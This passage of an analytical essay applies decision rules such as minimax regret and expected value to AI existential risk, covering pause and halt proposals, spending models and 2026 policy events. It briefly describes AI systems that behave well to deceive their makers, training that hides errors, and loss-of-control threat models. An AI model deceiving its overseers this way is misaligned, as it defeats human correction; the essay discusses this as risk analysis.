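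The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how much risk the money removes, but only one year when he works out the cost. If so, his shares are too high, some by a wide margin. People who think the danger is greater still have a case for spending. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and half of it is removable, the pivotal probability is 2.5%, which is above the threshold. Minimax regret favours the spending even in the baseline, because $5 million is far more than twice $85,000. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones does not claim to know exactly how much to spend.

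Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also points out in his slides for a *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid plainly killed people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate a safety budget from a slowdown. The probabilities come from surveys, whose answers depend on framing and on what respondents find easy to imagine. He asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. If it is worse, a calculation based on the price of individual lives undervalues the pivotal scenario.

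Lashkari also asks whether people who dislike unknown probabilities should replace Jones's objective with a max-min rule, which picks the action whose lowest expected payoff across a set of plausible probabilities is highest. In Jones's model, the result depends on which probability is in doubt. Suppose the total risk is known but the share that spending can remove could be anything from 0 to 1. Whatever people spend, the worst case is that none of the risk is removable, so the mere possibility of that case means the rule selects no safety spending. Minimax regret avoids this because it also counts what people would lose by doing nothing if the risk turned out to be removable.

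### Delay as a cost in lives

Money is probably not the largest cost of a Pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what delay costs the people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

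(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any x below about 97%.

People can also wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's basic model, the average number of years a person can expect if the launch comes at time t is

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400,

where P(t) is the chance that a launch at that time ends in catastrophe. The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the life expectancy afterwards. If safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. With a starting risk of 1%, immediate launch is best unless safety improves at an extreme rate. With a starting risk of 99% and no progress on safety, it is best never to launch.

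Under these assumptions, neither fixed ending is futile. If the launch is certain to go well, the average person loses about 34 years of life for each year of delay. If the launch is certain to kill everyone and will happen eventually, the average person gains about one year for each year of delay. Because of this asymmetry, delay helps on average only if doom is about 34 times as likely as safety, which explains the 97% figure.

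Suppose 100 points in the running table stand for 1,400 years of life and 0 for immediate extinction. In the Safe by default scenario, a five-year pause then loses about 11 points and a ten-year pause about 21. A pause would have to last 25 years to lose the 45 points assumed above. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, at which people care less about years further away. At that rate, even giving up superintelligence for good would lose only about 44 points on this scale, as long as superintelligence would make life longer but no better.

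Even a short pause could lose a great deal if it went wrong. Bostrom warns that a moratorium might become permanent, drive development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power accumulate and so make a later advance more explosive. Without discounting, a permanent ban loses 97 points in the safe scenario, so a five-year pause with a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent would lose about 40, enough to threaten Pause's lead.

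Delay also causes deaths in the pivotal scenarios, and those deaths matter more. Here each payoff is the percentage chance of a good launch, and the Pause lasts five years. In Bostrom's model, 12% of people now alive die in that time, so Pause keeps 88% of its old payoffs, plus a third of a point for the years people live while they wait. The other two options keep their old payoffs, with no deduction for the Safety push.

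| | Doomed | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Safety push | 0 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 32.1 |
| Pause | 0.3 | 88.6 | 44.5 | 62.1 | 35.5 |

The Safety push now wins. Pause's regret in the safe scenario is only 11.4, too small to affect the result. The winner changes because Pause falls further behind in the "Technique decides" scenario and leads by less in the "Time decides" scenario. On these assumptions, Pause stays first only if it lasts less than about three years and eight months.

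Bostrom recommends a third option, which is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is technically possible, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Objections to counting this way

Bostrom's basic model overstates the loss of life from a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years but too many deaths in the first years, since most people now alive are not old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people die each year. At that rate, a year's delay in a safe world would lose around 10 years of life per person instead of 34, and the Pause in the table could last roughly a decade before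 the Safety push became the better option.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model looks almost entirely at the wellbeing of people alive today, although many of them care about future generations and much else besides their own lifespans. He expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A payoff table has no obvious place for that requirement, because it compares results and doesn't record who agreed to the risk.

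Bostrom answered similar criticism in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that counting life-years misses these wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but said he was working out one component of a more complicated ethical view and would not endorse that component on its own. He said wishes about the survival of the world belonged in a separate analysis. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

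One participant in the same discussion argued that people usually care little about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, the continued burning of cheap fossil fuels, and a survey in which most respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad. A critic of the paper replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Whether the Safe by default scenario is futile depends on how outcomes are valued. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. On that scale, the loss from a five-year pause in a safe world is again negligible, and Pause is the minimax-regret choice in the original table. Jones's calculation shifts the same way when he counts one future generation, because the value of survival triples while the cost of the spending stays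 the same.

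## When a new option makes a hopeless scenario matter

Whether a scenario is futile also depends on which options the table lists. The Doomed column holds three zeros because Proceed, a Safety push and a Pause all end in extinction there. A strategy missing from the table might avoid extinction, and adding it would mean the column was no longer futile, even though the scenario itself had not changed.

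Suppose governments could also choose a Verified global halt. Every country stops developing the most capable systems, inspectors verify this, and the halt lasts until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. A Pause ends after some years whether or not they have shown this. The Halt's payoffs, invented like the others, are 60 in Doomed, 90 in Safe by default, 40 in Technique decides and 65 in Time decides. In Doomed, people survive without very capable AI, which is far better than extinction but well short of the best future. If AI is safe by default, people wait longer than necessary for its benefits. If technique decides, the halt also stops much of the work that would have taught researchers the safety method.

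With the Halt added to the original table, which leaves out costs, the regrets are:

| | Doomed | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety push | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Pause | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Verified global halt | 0 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 40 |

Minimax regret now selects the Halt, whose largest regret is 40. Each older option has a regret of 60 in the Doomed column, so the three tie, and their earlier ranking (Pause, then the Safety push, then Proceed) disappears. Safe by default is no longer strictly futile either, but only the Halt has any regret there.

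The size of the effect depends on how well the new option does in the formerly futile column. If it beats the old common payoff by g points, every older option gains the same regret g there, and its largest regret becomes

max[M(a), g],

where M(a) is its largest regret before the addition. Since g is the same for all of them, this column can make older options tie, but it can never reverse their order. If the Halt scored 35 in the Doomed scenario instead of 60, Pause's largest regret would rise from 30 to 35 and Pause would still win. The Halt wins only if it scores more than 40.

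### Milnor's axiom about added rows

Milnor had an axiom for this situation too, which he called Row Adjunction:

Adding a new option must not change the ranking of the old ones.

Minimax regret violates the condition that adding an option must not change how the old options rank, since Pause ranked above the Safety push before the Halt was added and ties with it afterwards. TU Delft teaches a weaker version that concerns only the winner. Under this version, a rule may switch to the new option but must not switch from one old option to another. Minimax regret satisfies it in the Halt example because the Halt itself wins.

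Other additions fail it. Suppose the original table gains a Crash programme, which assigns every available researcher to the safety problem and neglects everything else. It scores 100 in Technique decides, 10 in Time decides, and the same as the others in the two futile columns. The best payoff in Technique decides rises from 80 to 100, so Pause's regret there grows from 30 to 50. The Safety push's regret there rises only to 20, so its largest regret is still 40. Adding the Crash programme therefore switches the minimax-regret choice from Pause to the Safety push, even though the Crash programme itself is not chosen, because its largest regret is 60.

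Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives a similar case. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box to check, which carries a penalty.

| | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret | Largest regret with the new option |
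|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000 | −20,000 | | 20,000 |

At first the robot checks, because checking has the smallest maximum regret. Then it gets a new option with twice the gains and losses of continuing. Continuing now has the smallest maximum regret, so the robot continues instead of checking, even though the new option ties for last place.

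Expected value cannot behave like this, because it scores each option using only that option's payoffs. With a 10% probability on Doomed and 30% on each of the other scenarios, Proceed scores 39, the Safety push 63 and Pause 66. Adding the Halt, which scores 64.5, leaves the other scores unchanged. Maximin satisfies the row axiom for the same reason.

### Whether dependence on the list is a fault

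The TU Delft lecturer argues that if an option really is the best available, adding new options that the person rejects should not affect the decision. He considers the row axiom particularly important for his field, and the column axiom, which minimax regret satisfies, less so. He therefore favours equal weighting. He is not at all troubled by its weakness that splitting a scenario into duplicates can change the result.

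A partial defence starts from the kinds of additions that do no harm. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, discuss an axiom that the economist Jörg Stoye used to characterise minimax regret. They call it Independence of Never Strictly Optimal alternatives:

Adding an option that is not the sole best in any scenario must not change the ranking of the others.

Minimax regret satisfies this axiom because such an option doesn't change the best payoff in any column. A compromise that scored 60 in both pivotal scenarios and tied with the others elsewhere would rank first in the original table, with a largest regret of 20, and the three older options would keep their order. The Halt changes that order only because of its score in the Doomed column, since it falls short of the best payoff in the other three.

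The axiom protects a person from decoys, which are options added to make a similar but better option look attractive. Gulko and Leung cite an experiment in which 36% of 106 people chose a Cross pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered 115 other people an unattractive second pen as well, 46% chose the Cross pen. The second pen would not sway someone who follows minimax regret, because it is never the best choice. A lobbyist could still influence a minimax-regret analysis, but only by adding an option that somebody believes would be the best in some scenario.

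Gulko and Leung propose maximin safety to explain the decoy effect. This rule measures how far each option is above the worst option in each scenario, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. It would be useless for the running table. Every option is level with the worst in a futile scenario, so every option's smallest margin is zero and they all tie. A single safe-by-default scenario is enough to cause the same tie, so this rule is even more fragile than maximin.

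Puppe and Schlag's results imply that keeping the full row axiom means giving up part of Chernoff's condition, which says that a chance that events take the decision out of the person's hands must not affect the ranking. They start from conditions that maximin and minimax regret share, including that no scenario counts as more likely than another and that duplicating a scenario changes nothing. They also assume that the payoffs possible in different scenarios overlap. Minimax regret is then the only rule that satisfies the shared conditions, the weaker row axiom and Chernoff's condition. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies the shared conditions, the full row axiom and a limited form of Chernoff's condition. Since the two rules differ, no rule can satisfy the shared conditions together with the full row axiom and the full Chernoff condition. A person who keeps the shared conditions therefore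 has to choose between a ranking that ignores whatever nobody can influence and a ranking that ignores new options.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, proposes instead to use violations of the row axiom to identify ambiguity, meaning that a person perceives the probabilities as unknown. Halpern and Leung's work fits this view, because regret averaged with a single set of probabilities ranks options exactly as expected value does, so the ranking no longer depends on the list. Outside regret theory, though, the test can miss ambiguity, since someone who follows maximin also does without probabilities but never violates the row axiom.

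As a middle course, Halpern and Leung suggest multiplying the regrets under each hypothesis by a weight between 0 and 1 that changes with the evidence. If the robot learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis drops to about 0.39, because that news was much less likely if ten were broken. Continuing then has a weighted regret of just under 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues for a good reason. In the running table, if Doomed has weight w and every other scenario has weight 1, the largest weighted regret is 40 for the Halt and the greater of 60w and 30 for Pause. The Halt then wins only if w is above two-thirds, whereas under ordinary minimax regret it wins even if Doomed is very implausible.

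The defence is persuasive for the Halt but weaker for the Crash programme. If a Halt would have prevented extinction, people could have avoided that loss, and a rule based on avoidable losses should count it. Adding the Crash programme, however, does not change how Pause and the Safety push compare with each other, so it is hard to see why their order should reverse.

### The proposal for a global halt

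The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, centres its policy work on a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses the world might take. Barnett and Scher call them scenarios, but for governments acting together they are closer to options.

| Course | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war | Risk of locking in bad values or regimes |
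|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the United States races to control AI globally | High | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on much as now | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries deter one another's projects | Mid | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They think the default path would probably lead to extinction, and they regard every course except a halt as unacceptably dangerous. Someone who shares their view but lists only Proceed, a Safety push and a temporary Pause will see a column of zeros and may conclude that the situation is hopeless. Barnett and Scher instead conclude that a halt should be added to the list. They admit that it would be difficult to implement, would slow the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.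 They also think researchers might need decades to learn enough to end it safely.

Sabotage gets only a middling rating for loss of control, so it too might score some points in the Doomed scenario. If it scored 25 there and was not the best option in any other scenario, the Doomed scenario would no longer be futile, but Pause's largest regret would still be 30 and the choice would not change.

In its April 2026 *Summary* of this work, MIRI calls a global halt "the only sufficient response". It adds that if a halt is not yet politically feasible, governments should first build the off switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping. This would include tracking the advanced chips used to train AI, restricting the publication of certain algorithmic advances and steering key researchers towards safer work. In the payoff table, building the off switch is an option now that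 could add a Halt to the list of options later. Waiting could remove the Halt, because MIRI thinks chip controls would become much less promising if the supply chain, which now depends on a few firms, expands first.

Many critics doubt that the world could agree to stop. The LessWrong author who called a pause impossible expected rivals to cheat. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She believes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

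The claim that a halt is unattainable can enter the table in several ways. If it is literally true, the Halt row does not belong there, Doomed is futile again and Pause wins. If the critics mean that an attempt would probably fail, the option is to seek a halt, and its payoffs are averages. Suppose that a failed attempt still leaves a Pause in place. The largest regrets then depend on the chance of success:

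| | 30% chance | 70% chance | Certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety push | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Pause | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Seek a halt | 33 | 37 | 40 |

Seeking a halt becomes the minimax-regret choice once its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attempt led to the same outcome as Proceed, the chance would have to be above 75%.

An analyst might instead treat attainability as one more unknown and split every scenario in two, with a halt attainable in one half and unattainable in the other. Seeking a halt then has a largest regret of 40, against 60 for every other option, even if the chance of an agreement is one in a million. Slim hopes caused the same problem, and the remedy is again to average the chance into the payoffs unless people disagree widely about its size. If serious estimates run from 5% to 80%, the analyst can give each of those two figures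 its own column, and seeking a halt wins with a largest regret of 38, against 48 for Pause. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone has good reason to put the chance of an agreement above 60%.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about which options exist. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him while policymakers struggled to agree. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

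On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model, the most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and smaller-scale research was continuing. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

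These pauses show that a leading developer can choose to put off its largest projects for weeks. They are poor evidence that a global halt is available, and fall well short even of the table's Pause. If "One company waits six weeks" were a row, it would score 0 in the Doomed scenario, because the company resumes and its rivals never stopped, so the column would stay futile. Amodei argued that voluntary measures are not enough and that only law could make every company comply. The law he proposed would require testing and let a regulator ban the release of models that were too dangerous, which is much less than a halt.

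Governments have moved less. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would hold talks by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also said that they would keep competing, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies have signed a separate "Paris call" for AI safety. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, neither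 the United States nor China had joined, and it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

A warning channel could become part of an off switch, but it does not stop anyone from building anything. So far it supports only the row "Seek a halt", with a low chance of success.

A working paper from October, by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, might raise that chance. It proposes a "hardwired" pause on training for about ten years. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. The researchers think this could work because training requires enormous infrastructure and a few firms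 dominate much of the chip supply chain. The pause would also partly meet Wagman's condition, since the limits would be built into the hardware.

Whether this proposal would end the futility of the Doomed column depends on what happens after ten years. If training then resumes without a safety method, extinction is only delayed and the payoff is still close to 0, as with the Pause. If governments can renew the ban until it is safe to lift, the proposal is a version of the Halt.

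### Listing the options before labelling the scenarios

An analyst should write down the options before calling any scenario futile, and should recheck which scenarios are futile whenever the list changes. The list should contain only what the decision maker can do. A single government cannot choose a Verified global halt, but it can offer one, start building an off switch or refuse to negotiate. A group of governments that can bind its members has more options.

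Checking the labels takes little work. Adding an option changes the older options' regrets only in the columns where it beats all of them, because the best payoff in the other columns stays the same. Removing an option requires checking only the columns where it was the sole best. If talks collapsed and governments removed the Halt from the table, the best payoff in the Doomed column would fall from 60 to 0, the column would be futile again, and Pause would return to first place with a largest regret of 30.

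It is also safer to keep a futile column in the table than to delete it, because the column doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice while it is futile and may matter later. An analyst who had deleted Doomed before anyone proposed the Halt would compare the four options on the three remaining scenarios. The largest regrets would be 30 for Pause, 40 for the Safety push, 40 for the Halt and 60 for Proceed. The analyst would choose Pause, because the deleted scenario was the only one in which the Halt is the best option.

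## How expected value treats the same scenarios

Nobody needs minimax regret just to stop a hopeless scenario from paralysing a decision, because expected value gives such a scenario no influence either. The lead of option a over option b in expected value is

EV(a) − EV(b) = sum over all scenarios s of p(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)].

In a futile scenario the two payoffs are equal, so the bracket is zero regardless of the probability multiplying it. The table shows the expected values of the three original options under three sets of probabilities. In each set, the scenarios Technique decides and Time decides are equally likely.

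| Probability of the futile scenarios | Proceed | Safety push | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 55 | 60 |
| Doomed 90% | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Safe by default 90% | 91.5 | 95.5 | 96 |

Pause's expected value is 5 points higher than the Safety push's when neither futile scenario is possible, and half a point higher when either has a probability of 90%. If q is the combined probability of all the futile scenarios, the gap in expected value between any two options is (1 − q) times the gap calculated from the remaining scenarios alone. Since this factor is positive and the same for every pair of options, the ranking stays the same for any q below 100%.

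Two people who put the Doomed scenario at 10% and 99% should therefore choose the same strategy, provided that they agree on the odds between the pivotal scenarios and that the strategies cost the same. People can easily miss this because they usually state their pessimism as a single probability of catastrophe, which combines futile scenarios with pivotal ones. The payoffs can be read as percentage chances of survival. If the two pivotal scenarios are equally likely and nothing else is possible, Proceed leads to catastrophe 85% of the time and Pause 40%. If Doomed has a probability of 85% and Safe by default 15%, Proceed again leads to catastrophe 85% of the time, but so does every other option.

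### Where expected value and minimax regret disagree

Write t for the probability of Technique decides and m for that of Time decides. The Safety push gains 30 points on Pause in Technique decides and loses 40 in Time decides, so it has the higher expected value when

30t > 40m,

which means that Technique decides must be more than 4/3 as likely as Time decides. Minimax regret picks Pause at any odds. If Technique decides were 99 times as likely and there were no futile scenarios, the Safety push would average 79.5 points and Pause 50.2, and minimax regret would still pick Pause. As in the earlier example of costs, someone who trusts the odds has no good reason to follow it, and it is more useful when serious estimates fall on both sides of 4/3.

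New evidence about doom can change which option has the highest expected value, but only by changing these odds. Suppose Technique decides starts at 36%, Time decides at 24%, and the futile scenarios make up the remaining 40%. The odds are 3 to 2, and the Safety push is ahead. Researchers then discover that half of the situations they had counted under Technique decides are hopeless, because their safety method cannot work there. Technique decides falls to 18% while Time decides stays at 24%, so Pause takes the lead. If the discovery had halved both probabilities, the odds would still be 3 to 2 and the Safety push would still be ahead.

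When some strategies carry a fixed deduction, the probability of the futile scenarios can change which strategy has the highest expected value. Suppose the Safety push and Pause each lose 5 points in every scenario, and the probabilities are 90% for Doomed and 5% for each pivotal scenario. Proceed then has the highest expected value, at 1.5, followed by Pause at 1 and the Safety push at 0.5. When the pivotal scenarios are equally likely, Pause's lead over Proceed before the deduction is 45 × (1 − q), where q is the total probability of the futile scenarios. This lead falls below 5 once q exceeds 89%. Pause is still the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 30, compared with 40 for the Safety push and 55 for Proceed.

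The two rules also differ on nearly futile scenarios. If the Doomed column is changed to 0, 3, 1, as in the first section, and its probability stays at 90%, then without costs the Safety push averages 8.2 points and Pause 6.9, because 3 points in a very likely scenario outweigh 40 in an unlikely one. Any lead above about 0.56 points in that column puts the Safety push first. Under minimax regret, a gap that small cannot change the choice, however probable the column is. So someone who thinks doom very likely needs to check whether any option has a slightly better chance there if they follow expected value, but not if they follow minimax regret.

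### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

Since futile scenarios cancel, people sometimes advise leaving them out of planning altogether. Formally, this means conditioning on the futile scenarios being false, which divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − q so that they add up to 1. Every gap between options grows by the same factor, so the ranking does not change.

John Wentworth gives advice of this kind in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. If that loop works for AI alignment, he argues, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly focus on worlds where it fails. It might fail because AI capabilities jump suddenly and the first powerful system has to be right without a second try, because a system behaves well to deceive its makers, or because people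 do not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example of the last case, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that works in a garage, gets one, publishes the plans, and never thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb.

In the running table, Wentworth's advice amounts to deleting the Safe by default column, which does no harm because its three entries are equal. But options can still differ in worlds where we probably survive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that iteration works, and that one kind of research would raise the chance of survival in those worlds from 90% to 95%. Another kind would raise it from 10% to 25% in the worlds where iteration fails. The first adds 4 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds 3, so someone who ignored the worlds where iteration works would choose the less useful research.

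Wentworth's own examples raise a second difficulty. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, is uniquely bad because it fixes some errors and makes the remaining ones harder to see. He compares it to a software company that pays developers to reduce the number of error messages and ends up with a program that fails silently. If he is right, the failure of iteration is partly an outcome of which training method people choose, like falling off the ladder in Savage's example, and conditioning on it removes some of the effects the analyst wanted to compare. A world in which careful developers would notice and fix every problem, while careless ones would hide them, is a pivotal scenario.

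People disagree about whether care could be enough. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds to Wentworth by considering a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations like those in its training. It asks whether people could carefully improve such a system until it accepted correction in every situation. The piece still describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

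Others reason in the opposite direction from Wentworth. They say people should act as if alignment were easy, because everyone is doomed if it is hard. Tamsin Leake gives two replies in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first is that alignment is likely enough to be hard that, after weighing the probabilities, working on the hard version is still better. The second is that the difficulty of alignment is a logical fact, so nobody gets to save "those timelines" in which it is easy. If alignment is hard, it is hard in every future. Expected value gives the same ranking whether or not difficulty varies across futures, so the second reply matters mainly to someone who would settle for saving a share of them.

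Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* tries to separate good conditioning from bad. He warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", but he expects any successful plan to need several things, all of which must go right. He thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably won't come together in time.

The arithmetic supports him within limits. Suppose survival requires both a safety method, which has a 10% chance, and an international agreement, which has an independent 50% chance. The overall chance is 5%. Work on the method achieves nothing if the agreement fails, so a researcher choosing between two ways of improving the method may assume that the agreement succeeds. The assumption doesn't help with choosing between work on the method and work on the agreement. Raising the method's chance from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance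 to 10%, while raising the agreement's from 50% to 70% brings it only to 7%. When both are necessary, the larger proportional improvement raises the overall chance more. The assumption also fails if some option could save humanity without the agreement, because the worlds where the agreement fails are then no longer futile.

Commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player knows their outs, the cards that could still win the game, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who plays for the outs they have thought of may unknowingly destroy others. One commenter added that if things might turn out less bad than expected, playing for a particular out usually does worse than playing sensibly in general. The table may therefore omit gains from the cautious options in scenarios that look futile.

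A formula shows how small those gains can be and still matter. Suppose an analyst drops scenarios with a combined probability of q. Option a leads option b by G points on average in the scenarios that remain, and b leads by L in those that were dropped. Option a really has the higher expected value only if

L < G × (1 − q) / q.

A bold scheme scores 50 in a scenario with a 10% chance and 0 otherwise, while a cautious alternative scores 30 in that scenario. The scheme's lead there, G, is 20, and the probability of the other scenarios, q, is 90%, so the scheme wins only if the alternative averages less than about 2.2 points in the others. If the alternative averages 3, its expected score is 5.7, against 5 for the scheme. Yudkowsky's warning against assuming a convenient world involves three one-in-ten assumptions. Together they raise q to 99.9%, so an average lead of about 0.02 points in the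 neglected scenarios outweighs a 20-point lead in the favoured one.

One participant in the discussion of Ladish's post recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. Mathematically, any number of exactly futile scenarios can be dropped, but the limit is sensible because each assumption is another chance to misjudge a scenario and the tolerable error shrinks every time.

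Conditioning on the worlds where effort matters exaggerates the stakes, even when it is valid. If Doomed has a 90% probability, Pause beats Proceed by 45 points in those worlds but by only 4.5 points overall. The larger figure is fine for ranking strategies that cost the same, but deciding how much to spend, or whether to work on a different problem, requires the smaller one.

### Pessimism and the value of reducing risk

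In the Doomed scenario, AI causes a catastrophe that no option can prevent, so the scenario cancels out when options are compared by expected value. Unavoidable danger that comes after people have survived the danger they were working on does not cancel, because it lowers the value of having survived. For this reason, Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that pessimism about humanity's prospects often weakens the case for trying to improve them.

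His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction, written here as h. The expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = v × (1 − h) / h.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4 centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. It prevents extinction with probability f × h. Each time it does, humanity gains the present century and then the same uncertain future as before, which together are worth v + v × (1 − h)/h = v/h. Multiplying gives

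f × h × v/h = f × v.

The risk level cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one more century. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points d, its value is d × v/h, which is lower when the risk is higher. One percentage point is worth one-hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%.

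In the running table, later dangers reduce the payoff of surviving. If they halved the value of every surviving future, every entry would be halved and the options would stay in the same order. But with Doomed at 90%, Pause's lead over Proceed would shrink from 4.5 points to 2.25, and a 3-point penalty on Pause that was not also halved would put Proceed ahead.

Thorstad tries several ways of defending the pessimist's position. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from the present, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth only half a century, while the same proportional cut in a 0.2% risk is worth 50 centuries. Cutting a 20% risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

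The hypothesis that does preserve a high expected value for reducing risk is the "time of perils", on which risk is high now but will soon drop permanently to a low level. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% in each perilous century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
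|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Most of the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion comes from reaching the safe period. If the risk is h in each of N perilous centuries, that part of the value is proportional to h × (1 − h)^(N−1), which is largest when h equals 1/N. With five perilous centuries, a higher risk makes the cut more valuable up to 20% and less valuable beyond that. With only one, a higher risk always makes the cut more valuable. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, cutting the present risk by a tenth adds 20 centuries in expectation when the present risk is 20%, and 2 centuries when it is 2%.

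Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all sources. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mainly fear new technology. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage the risks.

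That exception is central to AI strategy. People who give the best future a payoff of 100 often assume that well-behaved superintelligence would also protect humanity from later dangers, which is close to the case of one perilous century. If they are right, pessimism about the AI transition can strengthen the case for safety work, as long as the same effort still removes the same fraction of the larger risk. Assigning a high probability to the Doomed scenario does not meet this condition, because it increases the total risk without increasing the part that anyone can remove.

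### A rule with probabilities that does not ignore futile scenarios

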